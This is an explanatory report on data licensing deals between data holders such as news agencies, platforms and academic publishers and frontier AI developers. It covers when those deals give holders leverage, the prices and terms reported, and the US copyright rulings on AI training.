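# Data access deals as leverage over frontier AI developers

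## What is a data access deal, and when does it give the data holder leverage?

A data access deal is an agreement in which a data holder, the party that controls a body of data, lets an AI developer use it for training, testing or live look-up in return for money or other terms. The buyers that attract most attention are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Data holders include newspapers, academic publishers, internet forums, libraries, firms that commission expert work, and governments. Most sell for the fee, but some people hope to use data as leverage. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, by the Substack writer guywj, describes countries without frontier developers of their own that want to trade national data for access to the best models. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*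 (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes using control over data to keep developers from building dangerous capabilities.

A small deal from November 2026 raises most of the issues. Just before the US midterm elections, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a licence with the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. On election night, users who asked Claude for the latest polling data got current answers that credited AP. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) relays the trade magazine Adweek's report of the deal, which relied on two unnamed people. Neither company disclosed the price or duration. As recently as August, according to digital media executives, Anthropic had no plans for such licences. It believed that what it took from publishers was already covered by fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted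 work without permission.

IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Adweek story, offers an explanation for Anthropic's first purchase of news content. Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to force the company to negotiate, and without fresh news Claude struggled with questions about current events. This may be an example of leverage, but Anthropic has not given its reasons, and the purchase looks modest. It is also unclear what Anthropic bought, since Ehsan describes polling data and IT之家 describes election results. Neither account mentions any term about how Anthropic builds or tests Claude.

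### Where data enters a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software splits a very large collection of text into tokens, each about four fifths of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token more likely. The model learns grammar and facts through an enormous number of these adjustments, rather than having them written in by hand.

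Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Specialists write sample answers, rank competing answers, or build training environments, which are automatically graded simulated tasks that the model practises by trial and error. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, but each item costs more to make.

Developers and outside evaluators then test the model on questions it has not seen. These tests are easily spoiled, because if the questions leak into training data, a high score may only show that the model remembers the answers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists this leakage among the few ways that using data can degrade it.

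Retrieval happens after release. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a licensed database and gives the model the documents it finds along with the question. The model writes its answer from them, and its weights don't change. AP's election-night numbers must have reached Claude's users this way, because no training run could have kept up with them. Using the finished product also produces new data. When an AI agent works inside a hospital or a ministry, guywj points out, the record of where it fails and where staff correct it is what a developer needs to improve the next version.

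One contract can cover several stages. In 2025, The New York Times agreed to let Amazon show summaries and excerpts of its articles in products such as the Alexa assistant and train Amazon's models on the articles (Reuters, *New York Times partners with Amazon for first AI licensing deal*, 2025). Training rights are becoming less common in licensing deals, according to Rob Kelly, who keeps a log of 99 such deals (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Some deals still include training rights. *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (Keys, 2026) describes an October 2026 deal that pays CNN for content Google may use in training.

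### Who holds the data

Hausenloy and colleagues sort the data supply chain by role. Journalists, researchers and people who post online produce data. Aggregators collect it. Common Crawl, for example, copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. Vendors sell data. Some, like Getty Images, own picture libraries, while others, like Scale AI, organise paid human work. Public bodies also belong on the list because they hold health records, satellite images and much else that no company could collect itself.

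The person who created a piece of data often can't refuse access to it. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google. In 17 of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, the intermediary shared none of the money with the original creators. Here, "data holder" means whoever can grant or refuse access, whatever their moral claim to the material.

### Leverage and the outside option

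Leverage is the ability to change a developer's conduct by granting, refusing or conditioning access to data. The idea owes much to *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), which defines data leverage as the power that comes from computing technologies' dependence on data that people generate. A group exerts this power by taking, or threatening to take, an action with data that harms an organisation's technology or helps a competitor's. The paper focuses on ordinary users and describes three such actions: withholding or deleting data (a "data strike"), feeding a system bad data, and giving good data to a rival.

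Vincent and colleagues also identified the main difficulty, which is that extra data brings diminishing returns. A model that has already learned from a huge collection loses little performance when a small group withdraws its data. The same data can greatly help a competitor that has little, though that competitor may still lack the capital to threaten the company the group is targeting. Diminishing returns also apply to a publisher or a ministry, but it has a larger collection and, unlike scattered users, can sign a contract that sets conditions.

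A data holder can ask for no more than the developer would lose by going without the data. That loss depends on the developer's outside option, meaning what the developer can still do, and how well, if no deal is made.

Suppose a live news feed would add $10 million a year to what a developer earns from its chatbot. A slower feed from another agency would add $7 million and cost $1 million, for a net gain of $6 million. The most the live feed's owner can charge is therefore $4 million a year, because at any higher price the developer would gain more from the slower feed.

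The cost of a conduct condition, a term that governs how the developer builds, tests or releases models, comes out of the same $4 million. If the agency insists on an outside safety test that would cost the developer $3 million in delay, the developer will pay at most $1 million in cash as well. If the test would cost $5 million, the developer will reject the feed even if it is free. A holder who wants safer conduct therefore has to give up money it could otherwise have collected, and bargaining skill can't secure a condition that costs the developer more than the data is worth to it.

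Frontier developers have several alternatives to a deal with any one data holder. They can use free public collections such as Common Crawl, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue hold down the price of private data. They can copy what is on the open web and defend the practice in court, as Anthropic was prepared to do, or buy from a different holder. They can also generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI models or programs, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas doubt that it can fully replace varied real-world data for rare cases and new fields.

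The holder also has an outside option, which may be poor. Licensing brings in most of AP's revenue, according to Ehsan, so refusing a deal would hurt AP directly.

### Why data is harder to control than chips

Data is what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use does not use it up, so the Associated Press (AP) can sell the same journalism many times. AP has licensed material to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It added Apple in November 2026 (Associated Press, *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, 2026).

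A data holder can sell the same data to many buyers, which raises its income but weakens its threat to withhold the data. A chip maker with more orders than chips can turn one customer away and sell the same chip to the next. A data holder that turns a customer away loses the fee, because the other buyers were going to pay anyway. The exception is an exclusive licence, for which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that buyers pay a premium. Holders sometimes accept the loss. The New York Times, for example, licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft over their use of it (Axios, *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*, 2025).

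Data is also easy to copy and hide. A collection worth millions fits on a few hard drives, and an outsider has no simple way to tell whether a developer has used it. Even honest sales are difficult, because a buyer can't judge a collection's quality without looking at it, and a buyer who has looked at all of it may also have copied it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox and think it helps explain why brokers have become gatekeepers in the market.

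Governments already use control over computing chips to influence AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why this is feasible. Chips are detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 advanced chips draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in a building that satellites can see. They are excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and measure their speed. Their supply chain is also concentrated, because one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only ASML makes. The paper rates chips "high" on all four properties. It rates data "low" on detectability and concentration, and "medium" on excludability and quantifiability.

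Those ratings describe data in general, and data varies far more than chips do. The sources disagree about how well a holder can keep others from using it. Hausenloy and colleagues call data "often non-excludable", while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think it has become effectively excludable now that websites restrict crawling. Much of the disagreement disappears once published material is distinguished from unpublished material. A newspaper article that has been online for ten years exists in countless copies, while a hospital's records exist in one place and the vote count that AP's staff will compile next November does not exist yet. Whether data gives its holder leverage therefore depends on the particular body of data and the particular use.

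### Four tests

Four conditions decide whether a data holder has leverage over a frontier developer:

1. The developer needs the data, in the sense that its next-best alternative is clearly worse.
2. The holder can refuse it, by law, by technical barriers, or because nobody else has a copy.
3. Control sits in few hands, so that the developer cannot go to a neighbour for the same thing.
4. The need recurs, so that the holder still has something to offer after the first delivery.

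AP's election data meets the conditions for leverage fairly well. Users want the figures on election night, AP can withhold a live feed, few organisations collect comparable numbers across the country, and each election requires new data. General web text meets almost none of the conditions. Many collections fall somewhere in between, and a holder that meets three conditions may still have very little leverage. For example, guywj observes that sensor readings from factories are valuable and constantly renewed, but thousands of separate firms own them and no one can enforce terms on behalf of all.

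### Stock and flow

The last condition depends on whether the data is a stock or a flow, a distinction guywj treats as central. A stock is a fixed collection that the holder can hand over once, while a flow is data that keeps being produced, so the developer must obtain it repeatedly.

AP has sold OpenAI both a stock of data and a flow of it. The stock was part of AP's text archive, which OpenAI licensed in July 2023 (Associated Press, 2023). Engadget's *AP and OpenAI enter into two-year partnership to help train algorithmic models* says the material went back to 1985 and that OpenAI would use it for training. The flow, sold in May 2026, is AP's vote counts for national, state and local races through the 2028 general election, according to Associated Press' *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). If AP stopped sending the counts, ChatGPT would have no AP count to show the next day.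 AP can't cause a comparable loss with the archive it has already sold.

An engineer can't simply remove the AP archive from a model after pretraining, because no separate part of the model corresponds to it. Each token changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and later tokens change the same weights again. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars long after the engineer who ordered it has gone home. What people wrote and how they ranked a model's answers persist in the weights in much the same way, although training transforms them.

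A data holder who wants its data removed from a trained model must get the developer to retrain the model without it or delete the model. Vincent and colleagues cite a precedent from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. No ordinary licence gives a publisher power comparable to the regulator's.

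A stock of data can still support one good bargain if the holder gets everything it wants before delivery. Developers also train new models regularly, so a contract could demand a new payment or promise for each one. Such a contract is hard to enforce because the developer already has the copy and the holder cannot easily see what went into the next training run. Some holders avoid this problem by never handing over a copy. Ukraine, for example, lets partners train on its battlefield footage without physically transferring it.

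A data holder that keeps generating new data has leverage at renewal only if the developer's product would get noticeably worse without the updates. Britain's National Health Service generates patient data continuously, but guywj suspects that a frontier developer could extract so much from a single bulk training run that losing later updates might not matter for years.

This is why guywj ranks pretraining as the worst stage to sell data and retrieval as close to the best. In retrieval, the holder keeps the data and the developer needs access to it again for every question. Some contracts already reflect this by tying payment to use. The publisher People Inc. charges Microsoft by use and OpenAI a lump sum, which its chief executive compared to "a la carte" and "all you can eat", according to Digiday. Payment under Yahoo's new collective licence also varies with how much of a publisher's content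 an AI product uses (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

guywj's ranking leaves out a distinction that matters for safety, which is whether the data changes the model. Retrieval data improves a product's answers without changing the model. If AP cut off Anthropic, Claude would have less information about the next election but would be just as capable of writing software or planning a cyberattack. Pretraining data does shape the model, but the holder's influence ends once the developer has it. Post-training data falls between the two, since it changes how the model behaves and each new round of training needs more of it. Even there, guywj warns, a sufficiently capable base model may eventually need less specialised material, which would weaken the holder's position.

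## What have the deals signed so far paid for and required?

OpenAI's purchase of part of AP's archive in July 2023 was among the first such deals, and about a hundred are now public. Rob Kelly had logged 91 deals when he published Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) in June, and 99 by September. Logue's *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) also counted more than 90 in June. Of Kelly's 91 deals, OpenAI signed 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta, and news publishers were the sellers in 48.

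Many more deals are probably secret. JC Cangilla, who used to make content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Some become public by accident. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that Roger Lynch, the magazine publisher's departing chief executive, disclosed the deal at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. White (2026), in *Pay Us for Our Content*, cites a headline about a secret €40 million deal between Google and the Belgian newspaper group Mediahuis.

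Prices are even harder to find. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker run by a public relations firm, gives a dollar figure for only about one in five of its deals, and both parties have confirmed few of them. The table below gives the better-known sums. Most come from a compilation by the business news site Quartz, which draws on company filings and press reports. The two Indian figures come from Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), which attributes them to the trade site E4m.

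| Data holder and developer | Signed | Reported sum | Length | Source of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | over $250 million in total | 5 years | Quartz |
| Reddit, Google | early 2024 | about $60 million a year | 2 to 3 years | Quartz |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | up to $50 million a year | 3 years | Davies |
| Shutterstock, several large technology companies | 2023–2024 | $25–50 million per deal | not stated | Quartz |
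| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | several years | Quartz |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023 | about $13 million a year | 3 years | Quartz |
| Wiley, unnamed company | fiscal 2024 | $23 million | not stated | Quartz |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), OpenAI | May 2024 | at least $16 million | not stated | Quartz |
| Informa (owner of Taylor & Francis), Microsoft | May 2024 | $10 million initially | not stated | Quartz |
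| Financial Times, OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million a year | not stated | Quartz |
| Bennett, Coleman (Times of India), OpenAI | September 2026 | about $5 million a year | not stated | Tobitt |
| Indian Express Group, OpenAI | September 2026 | about $3 million a year | not stated | Tobitt |

Trackers' figures for the same deal differ, sometimes by a lot. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* puts Axel Springer's deal at $1–5 million, while Quartz reports a total of about $39 million over three years. It also lists both the Financial Times and Informa deals at "$450M ARR". ARR usually means annual recurring revenue, which measures a whole business, and the same number for two unrelated companies looks like a data-entry error. Averaging such lists to estimate the price of news would carry these mistakes into the estimate.

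### News publishers

AP's 2023 deal with OpenAI and Axel Springer's, five months later, set two patterns. AP let OpenAI train on its archive, and according to Fortune (2023), the agreement did not cover what ChatGPT produced. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, also sold training rights, and agreed that ChatGPT would summarise its articles in answers, with links and attribution.

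The largest news deal followed in May 2024. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes access to current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London, The Australian and other titles. OpenAI may display that content in answers and use it to "enhance its products", which could include training. According to Everything-PR, Meta's 2026 agreement with News Corp covers both Meta's chatbot and model training.

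The two contracts could bring News Corp about $100 million a year. That is roughly 1% of its revenue, which AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026) gives as $9.03 billion for the year to June. Their share of profit would be much larger because the articles are already written, so licensing them costs News Corp almost nothing. Kelly calls the income "gravy" in his interview with The Media Copilot. At $100 million a year, licensing would bring in $25 million a quarter before tax, compared with net income of $230 million in the June quarter. News Corp could survive without its AI contracts, but its shareholders would notice the loss, which weakens any threat to walk away over something other than money.

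The New York Times had an earlier arrangement with Google worth $100 million. Kelly thinks the Times learned from it what its content was worth, which helps explain why the paper sued OpenAI so quickly instead of taking a deal.

Kelly believes OpenAI pays these prices partly for what the articles add to a model, and partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits and win goodwill among publishers it may need later. No public contract shows how much of the fee is for the data and how much is for avoiding lawsuits. A publisher paid mostly not to sue would lose its bargaining power if courts ruled for the developers, even if its journalism were just as useful as before.

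Many publishers also accept payment in products. According to OpenAI (2025), The Guardian planned to roll out ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations, across its business when it became an OpenAI partner in February 2025. LVMH, the French luxury group that owns Les Echos and Le Parisien, made a similar arrangement for its media division in November 2026, according to OpenAI. OpenAI funded four local newsrooms for the news site Axios, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and Digiday describes this as a first for a publisher deal. Everything-PR reports that the Canadian local news company Village Media received funding, technical support and credits for using OpenAI's models, with no cash figure disclosed.

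Payment in kind costs a developer less than its list price because serving one more customer is cheap. It also changes the next negotiation, because a newsroom that has built its routines around ChatGPT loses the tool as well as the fee if talks break down.

### Platforms, pictures and music

Reddit is probably a hard supplier to replace, because its users keep writing new posts on almost every subject. Its 2024 stock market prospectus disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total over two to three years. The best-known licence lets Google train its Gemini models on Reddit's posts. OpenAI signed a deal in May 2024 for an undisclosed sum.

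In July 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals" and that Reddit's data had become "more essential". Quartz reports that Reddit was discussing "dynamic pricing" with Google and OpenAI, under which they would pay Reddit more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers.

A year later, Reddit's shares fell 21%, their worst drop ever, after it reported earnings without announcing a new licence, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Quarterly sales had still risen 61% to $805 million. Google's fee, at about $15 million a quarter, would be less than 2% of that, so Reddit can more easily refuse a poor offer than a publisher like AP, which earns most of its income from licensing.

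But Google also supplies Reddit with visitors. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* describes the complaint that Google turns Reddit discussions into answers people read without leaving Google. In *RedditのGoogle契約は、売るほど自分の首を絞める構造だった*, a Japanese newsletter on publishing, アヨハタ (2026) describes the collapse of the two companies' good relations and argues in the title that the more Reddit sold under the contract, the more it harmed itself. Contracts of two to three years signed in early 2024 would end between early 2026 and early 2027, so a dispute at this point is unsurprising. It is unclear whether Reddit is prepared to leave or is bargaining in public.

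Media and the Machine counts six public AI deals for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. The foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, sells large users a fast and reliable feed of text that anyone may already copy under an open licence. Developers pay for convenience, so a company that Wikimedia turned away would lose the feed but could still legally copy the articles.

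Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs and video, earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023 and expected $138 million in 2024, according to Quartz. Open Data Labs lists Meta, OpenAI, Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, LG and the start-up Reka among Shutterstock's buyers. Shutterstock made this money by repeatedly selling much the same library rather than withholding it.

Music companies have gone further than most publishers in restricting what a licensed AI product can do. In October 2025, Universal Music Group settled a lawsuit with Udio, a start-up whose software generates songs, and the two announced that users' creations would stay inside a "walled garden" rather than spread freely to other services. Warner Music's agreement with Suno, a rival song generator, limited users' downloads. The labels won these restrictions with a few large catalogues and pending lawsuits. Neither Udio nor Suno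 is a frontier developer, though, and a song generator has little to offer without licensed music, while a company such as Google can drop one supplier and still offer a chatbot.

### Scholarly publishers and their authors

Developers want academic publishers' large collections of edited, specialised text, which are often behind paywalls. Wiley followed its $23 million deal with a second worth $21 million. Informa expected more than $75 million in total AI revenue in the year it signed with Microsoft, compared with an initial $10 million from that contract.

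The publishers could sign because they controlled the rights to books and papers that other people had written. After Informa announced the Microsoft agreement in 2024, some Taylor & Francis authors complained publicly about money and about the publisher neither asking them nor offering a way to opt out.

*Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI?*, by Brand, Carrera and colleagues, draws on written responses from more than 850 academic book authors. Most did not oppose generative AI, but they strongly favoured consent, attribution and payment as conditions for using their work. They also preferred an opt-in system, where a publisher includes a book only if its author agrees, to an opt-out system, where silence counts as agreement. Amy Brand directs the MIT Press, which has its own stake in the question.

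Some book publishers already ask authors before licensing their books. Open Data Labs describes a three-year deal in which HarperCollins licensed nonfiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title, and authors could decline. Bloomsbury offered authors a 20% royalty if they opted in to future licences. Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors that a licence would also give the press legal protection against scraping and piracy.

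Asking every author for permission is slow, and a publisher that waits for replies may end up with a much smaller collection to sell. *The Third Option* (Ochiai, 2026) proposes asking as part of normal publishing. After a journal accepts an article, the author may sign an addendum that permits specified AI training uses in return for a benefit. This timing keeps the request from influencing the editors' decision. The publisher can then offer developers a dataset with records of where each text came from, clear rights to any third-party material, and contractual assurances about permitted uses and auditing.

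Ochiai accepts that engineers have no practical way to remove an article's influence from a trained model, so an author who changes their mind can withdraw it only from later releases of the dataset. The addendum is still a proposal, and he sets out a method for testing it. If it worked, opt-in might give publishers some extra leverage, because a company worried about lawsuits may pay for a signed record of the author's permission, which it can't get by scraping.

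Brand and colleagues also advise publishers to make deals that both sides renegotiate at fixed points, for instance every two years. They prefer retrieval to pretraining because attribution is more reliable and the arrangement is easier to change if the licence changes. They propose that publishers score AI companies on climate impact, public benefit commitments and how accessible their models are. One author they quote thinks a press like theirs has "the ability and the right to take a normative stance" on the future of AI because it holds data that developers want.

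### From training rights to live access

Developers have increasingly paid to consult material when a user asks a question. In Kelly's June count, the number of deals that included live access or attribution rose quickly.

| Public deals in Kelly's log | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, projected in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deals | 12 | 28 | fewer than in 2024, by Kelly's account | 36 |
| Deals with live access or attribution | 2 | 11 | 18 | 34 |

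About one deal in six included live access in 2023 and four in ten did in 2024, and Kelly expected nearly every 2026 deal to include it. The totals are hard to reconcile. Subtracting the first two years' deals from 91 leaves 51 for 2025 and early 2026. If there were fewer than 28 in 2025, there must have been at least 24 in the first half of 2026, a much faster pace than 36 a year. The trend is more reliable than the exact counts. In September Kelly said training was the emphasis in 40 to 50% of current deals, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 had included it.

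Developers' products explain much of the change. Meta has been launching its AI assistant, Muse, in new countries, and Davies points out that each new country brings users who ask about local news, sport and politics. Neither an archive nor a publisher in another country can answer those questions. Meta's partners already include Le Monde in France and News Corp's British titles. Apple has offered deals to more than 20 national, international and local news organisations for its Siri assistant, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

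Early contracts mostly set a flat annual fee, but some newer ones pay by use. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), publishers in Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace earn money when an AI product uses their content. The launch partners include AP, USA Today Co. and People Inc., and the first buyer is Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. Amazon pays the British newspaper group Reach by use, Everything-PR reports. Payments under Yahoo's collective licence also depend on whether the AI product credits the publisher, and using an article only to check a fact may earn less, according to Deck. Some contracts still set flat fees, including People Inc.'s with Meta.

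Live access is a continuing supply, so it should improve a holder's position at renewal. Pay-per-use weakens part of this advantage, because the buyer decides how often to use the content. Suppose a newspaper earns $4 million a year at a fixed rate per use. If the developer starts sending half of the relevant questions to another paper, the first paper's income falls to $2 million without any breach or renegotiation. A flat fee would have protected that income until the end of the term. Publishers can reduce this risk by demanding a guaranteed minimum payment, but reports of pay-per-use deals rarely give such details.

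A data holder is in a stronger position if it can also sell elsewhere. Digiday's *The Economist licenses its content to enterprise clients’ private LLMs* describes publishers that let banks, consultancies and other corporate clients connect their private models to a news archive. The Financial Times sells the same kind of access. If these sales grow, losing a contract with OpenAI or Google will hurt such publishers less. They don't currently disclose the clients or the revenue.

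Evidence from renewals is thin. Future, the British owner of PC Gamer and GamesRadar+, first signed with OpenAI in 2024 and renewed in December 2026. *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026) confirms that Future's articles will keep appearing in ChatGPT. *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership* (Kerr, 2026) adds that every part of the company will get ChatGPT Enterprise, and that Future was cutting jobs after a £202.2 million annual loss. The price is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Future got a better deal the second time. A company cutting jobs after such a loss is in a weak position to bargain. Axel Springer's contract, if it ran for the reported three years, ends at about the same time, and its successor would be a better test of whether publishers can improve their terms.

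Developers kept signing partners throughout autumn 2026. Anthropic signed AP, Meta signed Condé Nast, and Google signed Reach and CNN, in addition to the deals with the Indian groups and Apple's partners. By October, Google was paying more than 400 publications in a pilot programme for AI features in its products, according to Everything-PR. A developer with more publishers can more easily replace any one of them, unless that publisher is the only good source on a place or subject.

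### Terms other than price

Attribution is the most common publicly disclosed condition. Axel Springer, The Guardian and Axios obtained links or credit in ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's announcement of its November 2026 agreement with the French newspaper group Groupe Figaro, ChatGPT may show summaries and excerpts with links to the full stories, and Le Figaro keeps "full editorial independence and control over its journalism". The announcement includes nothing about price or training.

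Publishers also limit how much text a product may reproduce. Informa told investors in 2024 that its Microsoft agreement restricted word-for-word extracts and recognised the importance of detailed citations. A reader who can get a whole chapter from a chatbot has little reason to buy the book. The restriction covers only the models' output, so Microsoft can still train them on the complete text.

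Other terms control who can use the material and for how long. Known contracts run from two to five years. OpenAI's licence with News Corp covers News Corp's news titles but not its other businesses, such as HarperCollins. The Economist's corporate clients may use its articles only within their own closed systems, so they cannot pass the archive on. Wiley offers its content inside Anthropic's Claude to users who subscribe to both, so access ends when either subscription does.

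A few agreements touch on the developer's conduct, but only lightly. News Corp promised to share journalistic expertise with OpenAI to help maintain high standards of journalism. OpenAI's deal with Yelp, the review site, includes a button that lets a user looking for a plumber request a quote, which sends business to Yelp. Le Figaro's staff will follow the newspaper's own AI charter when they use OpenAI's tools, but the charter does not cover how OpenAI trains its models.

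No publicly known deal contains a term about AI safety. According to announcements and press reports, no data holder has required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, let outsiders inspect it, secure its weights against theft or delay a release. An unpublished contract could contain such a clause, but this seems unlikely, because the publisher would have good reason to announce it and the developer could present it as evidence of responsibility.

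The absence of safety terms doesn't prove that developers would refuse them, because there is no public record of a data holder asking. Publishers negotiated for income, credit and readers, which they were losing to AI, and asking for a safety test would have used up bargaining power without replacing any of them. Even the academic authors whom Brand and colleagues surveyed, who cared about more than money, mainly wanted a say over their own work.

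## Can data holders stop developers from using their material without a deal?

A data holder gains little by refusing a deal if the developer can take the material anyway. Copyright law can make unlicensed copying expensive, and technical controls can keep a developer's crawlers out. Both protect unpublished and paywalled material better than open web pages. Courts may also give holders more control over live look-up of their material than over its use in training.

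### Fair use and its four factors

Fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying, has no fixed list of permitted uses. A judge weighs four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose of the copying. A "transformative" use, which does something new with the work instead of replacing it, counts in the copier's favour. A commercial one tends to count against.
2. The kind of work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing.
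3. The amount taken, compared with the whole work and with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the work, which may include the market for licensing it.

The law firm Klehr notes that the first US judge to apply these factors to AI training, in 2025, gave most weight to market harm and then to purpose. The case concerned Ross Intelligence, a start-up whose legal search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are public, but Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of each point of law. A contractor for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers drew on thousands of headnotes for the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

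Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020, and Ross shut down the next year. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross. Its opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), holds that copyright protects 2,243 of Thomson Reuters's headnotes and that Ross did not make fair use of them.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the reasoning on each factor. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only to teach its software what a good answer looked like, and that its customers never saw them. The judges considered the finished product instead of the training step. Westlaw and Ross both helped lawyers find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had copied under 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but even that was more than it needed, because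 it could have written its questions from ten million free opinions. The 2025 judge had counted the amount in Ross's favour. Market harm was the easiest factor to decide, since Ross advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw.

Ross's software generated no text, and the judges called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the ruling damages fair use and misapplies merger, the rule that copyright does not cover an idea that people can express in only a few ways. If other courts adopt the ruling's method, a chatbot that answers questions about today's news looks more exposed to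 copyright claims than one that writes software, because it serves the same purpose as a newspaper.

The Third Circuit refused on 2 December 2026 to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). The justices accept only a small fraction of such requests.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

Two federal judges in California ruled on generative models in June 2025, and both sided with the developer on training. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a case brought by a group of authors, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on their books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also approved Anthropic's buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

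Alsup ruled separately on the pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent central collection, which he held was not fair use. Facing a trial over damages, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them, but not to destroy or retrain any model, so whatever Claude had learned from the books stayed in its weights.

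Other developers may have used the same pirate libraries, and Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026) predicts that the settlement will push some of them towards licences. But Anthropic paid the authors because it had pirated their books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys and scans one second-hand copy of each title would owe them nothing. Developers therefore have a very cheap alternative to a deal for published books, and the text alone would be worth no more to them than the price of a used paperback. A publisher could still charge for clean files, speed or material that never appeared in print.

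Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta two days after Bartz, and his ruling was a narrow win for the developer. Thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models, and Meta's defense included evidence that a single book adds almost nothing to a model. Chhabria ruled for Meta but blamed the authors' lawyers for bringing weak arguments. He thought a better case could have shown market dilution, in which a model trained on books helps people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less, even if no new book copies an old one. His ruling bound only those thirteen authors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in front of each judge.

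The judges in these three cases also split over lost licence fees, which affects every holder who hopes to sell data. A publisher can argue that when a developer copies its work for free, it loses the fee the developer would otherwise pay. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument as circular, because it assumes the developer needed permission. The 2025 judge in Ross accepted that a potential market for training data counts. If his view prevails, each new deal will help the next plaintiff, because it is evidence that the market exists.

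### The New York Times case

The largest test is the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan, which combines The New York Times' 2023 lawsuit with about a dozen others. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November. Publishers, record labels and writers' unions backed the plaintiffs. Library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, backed OpenAI.

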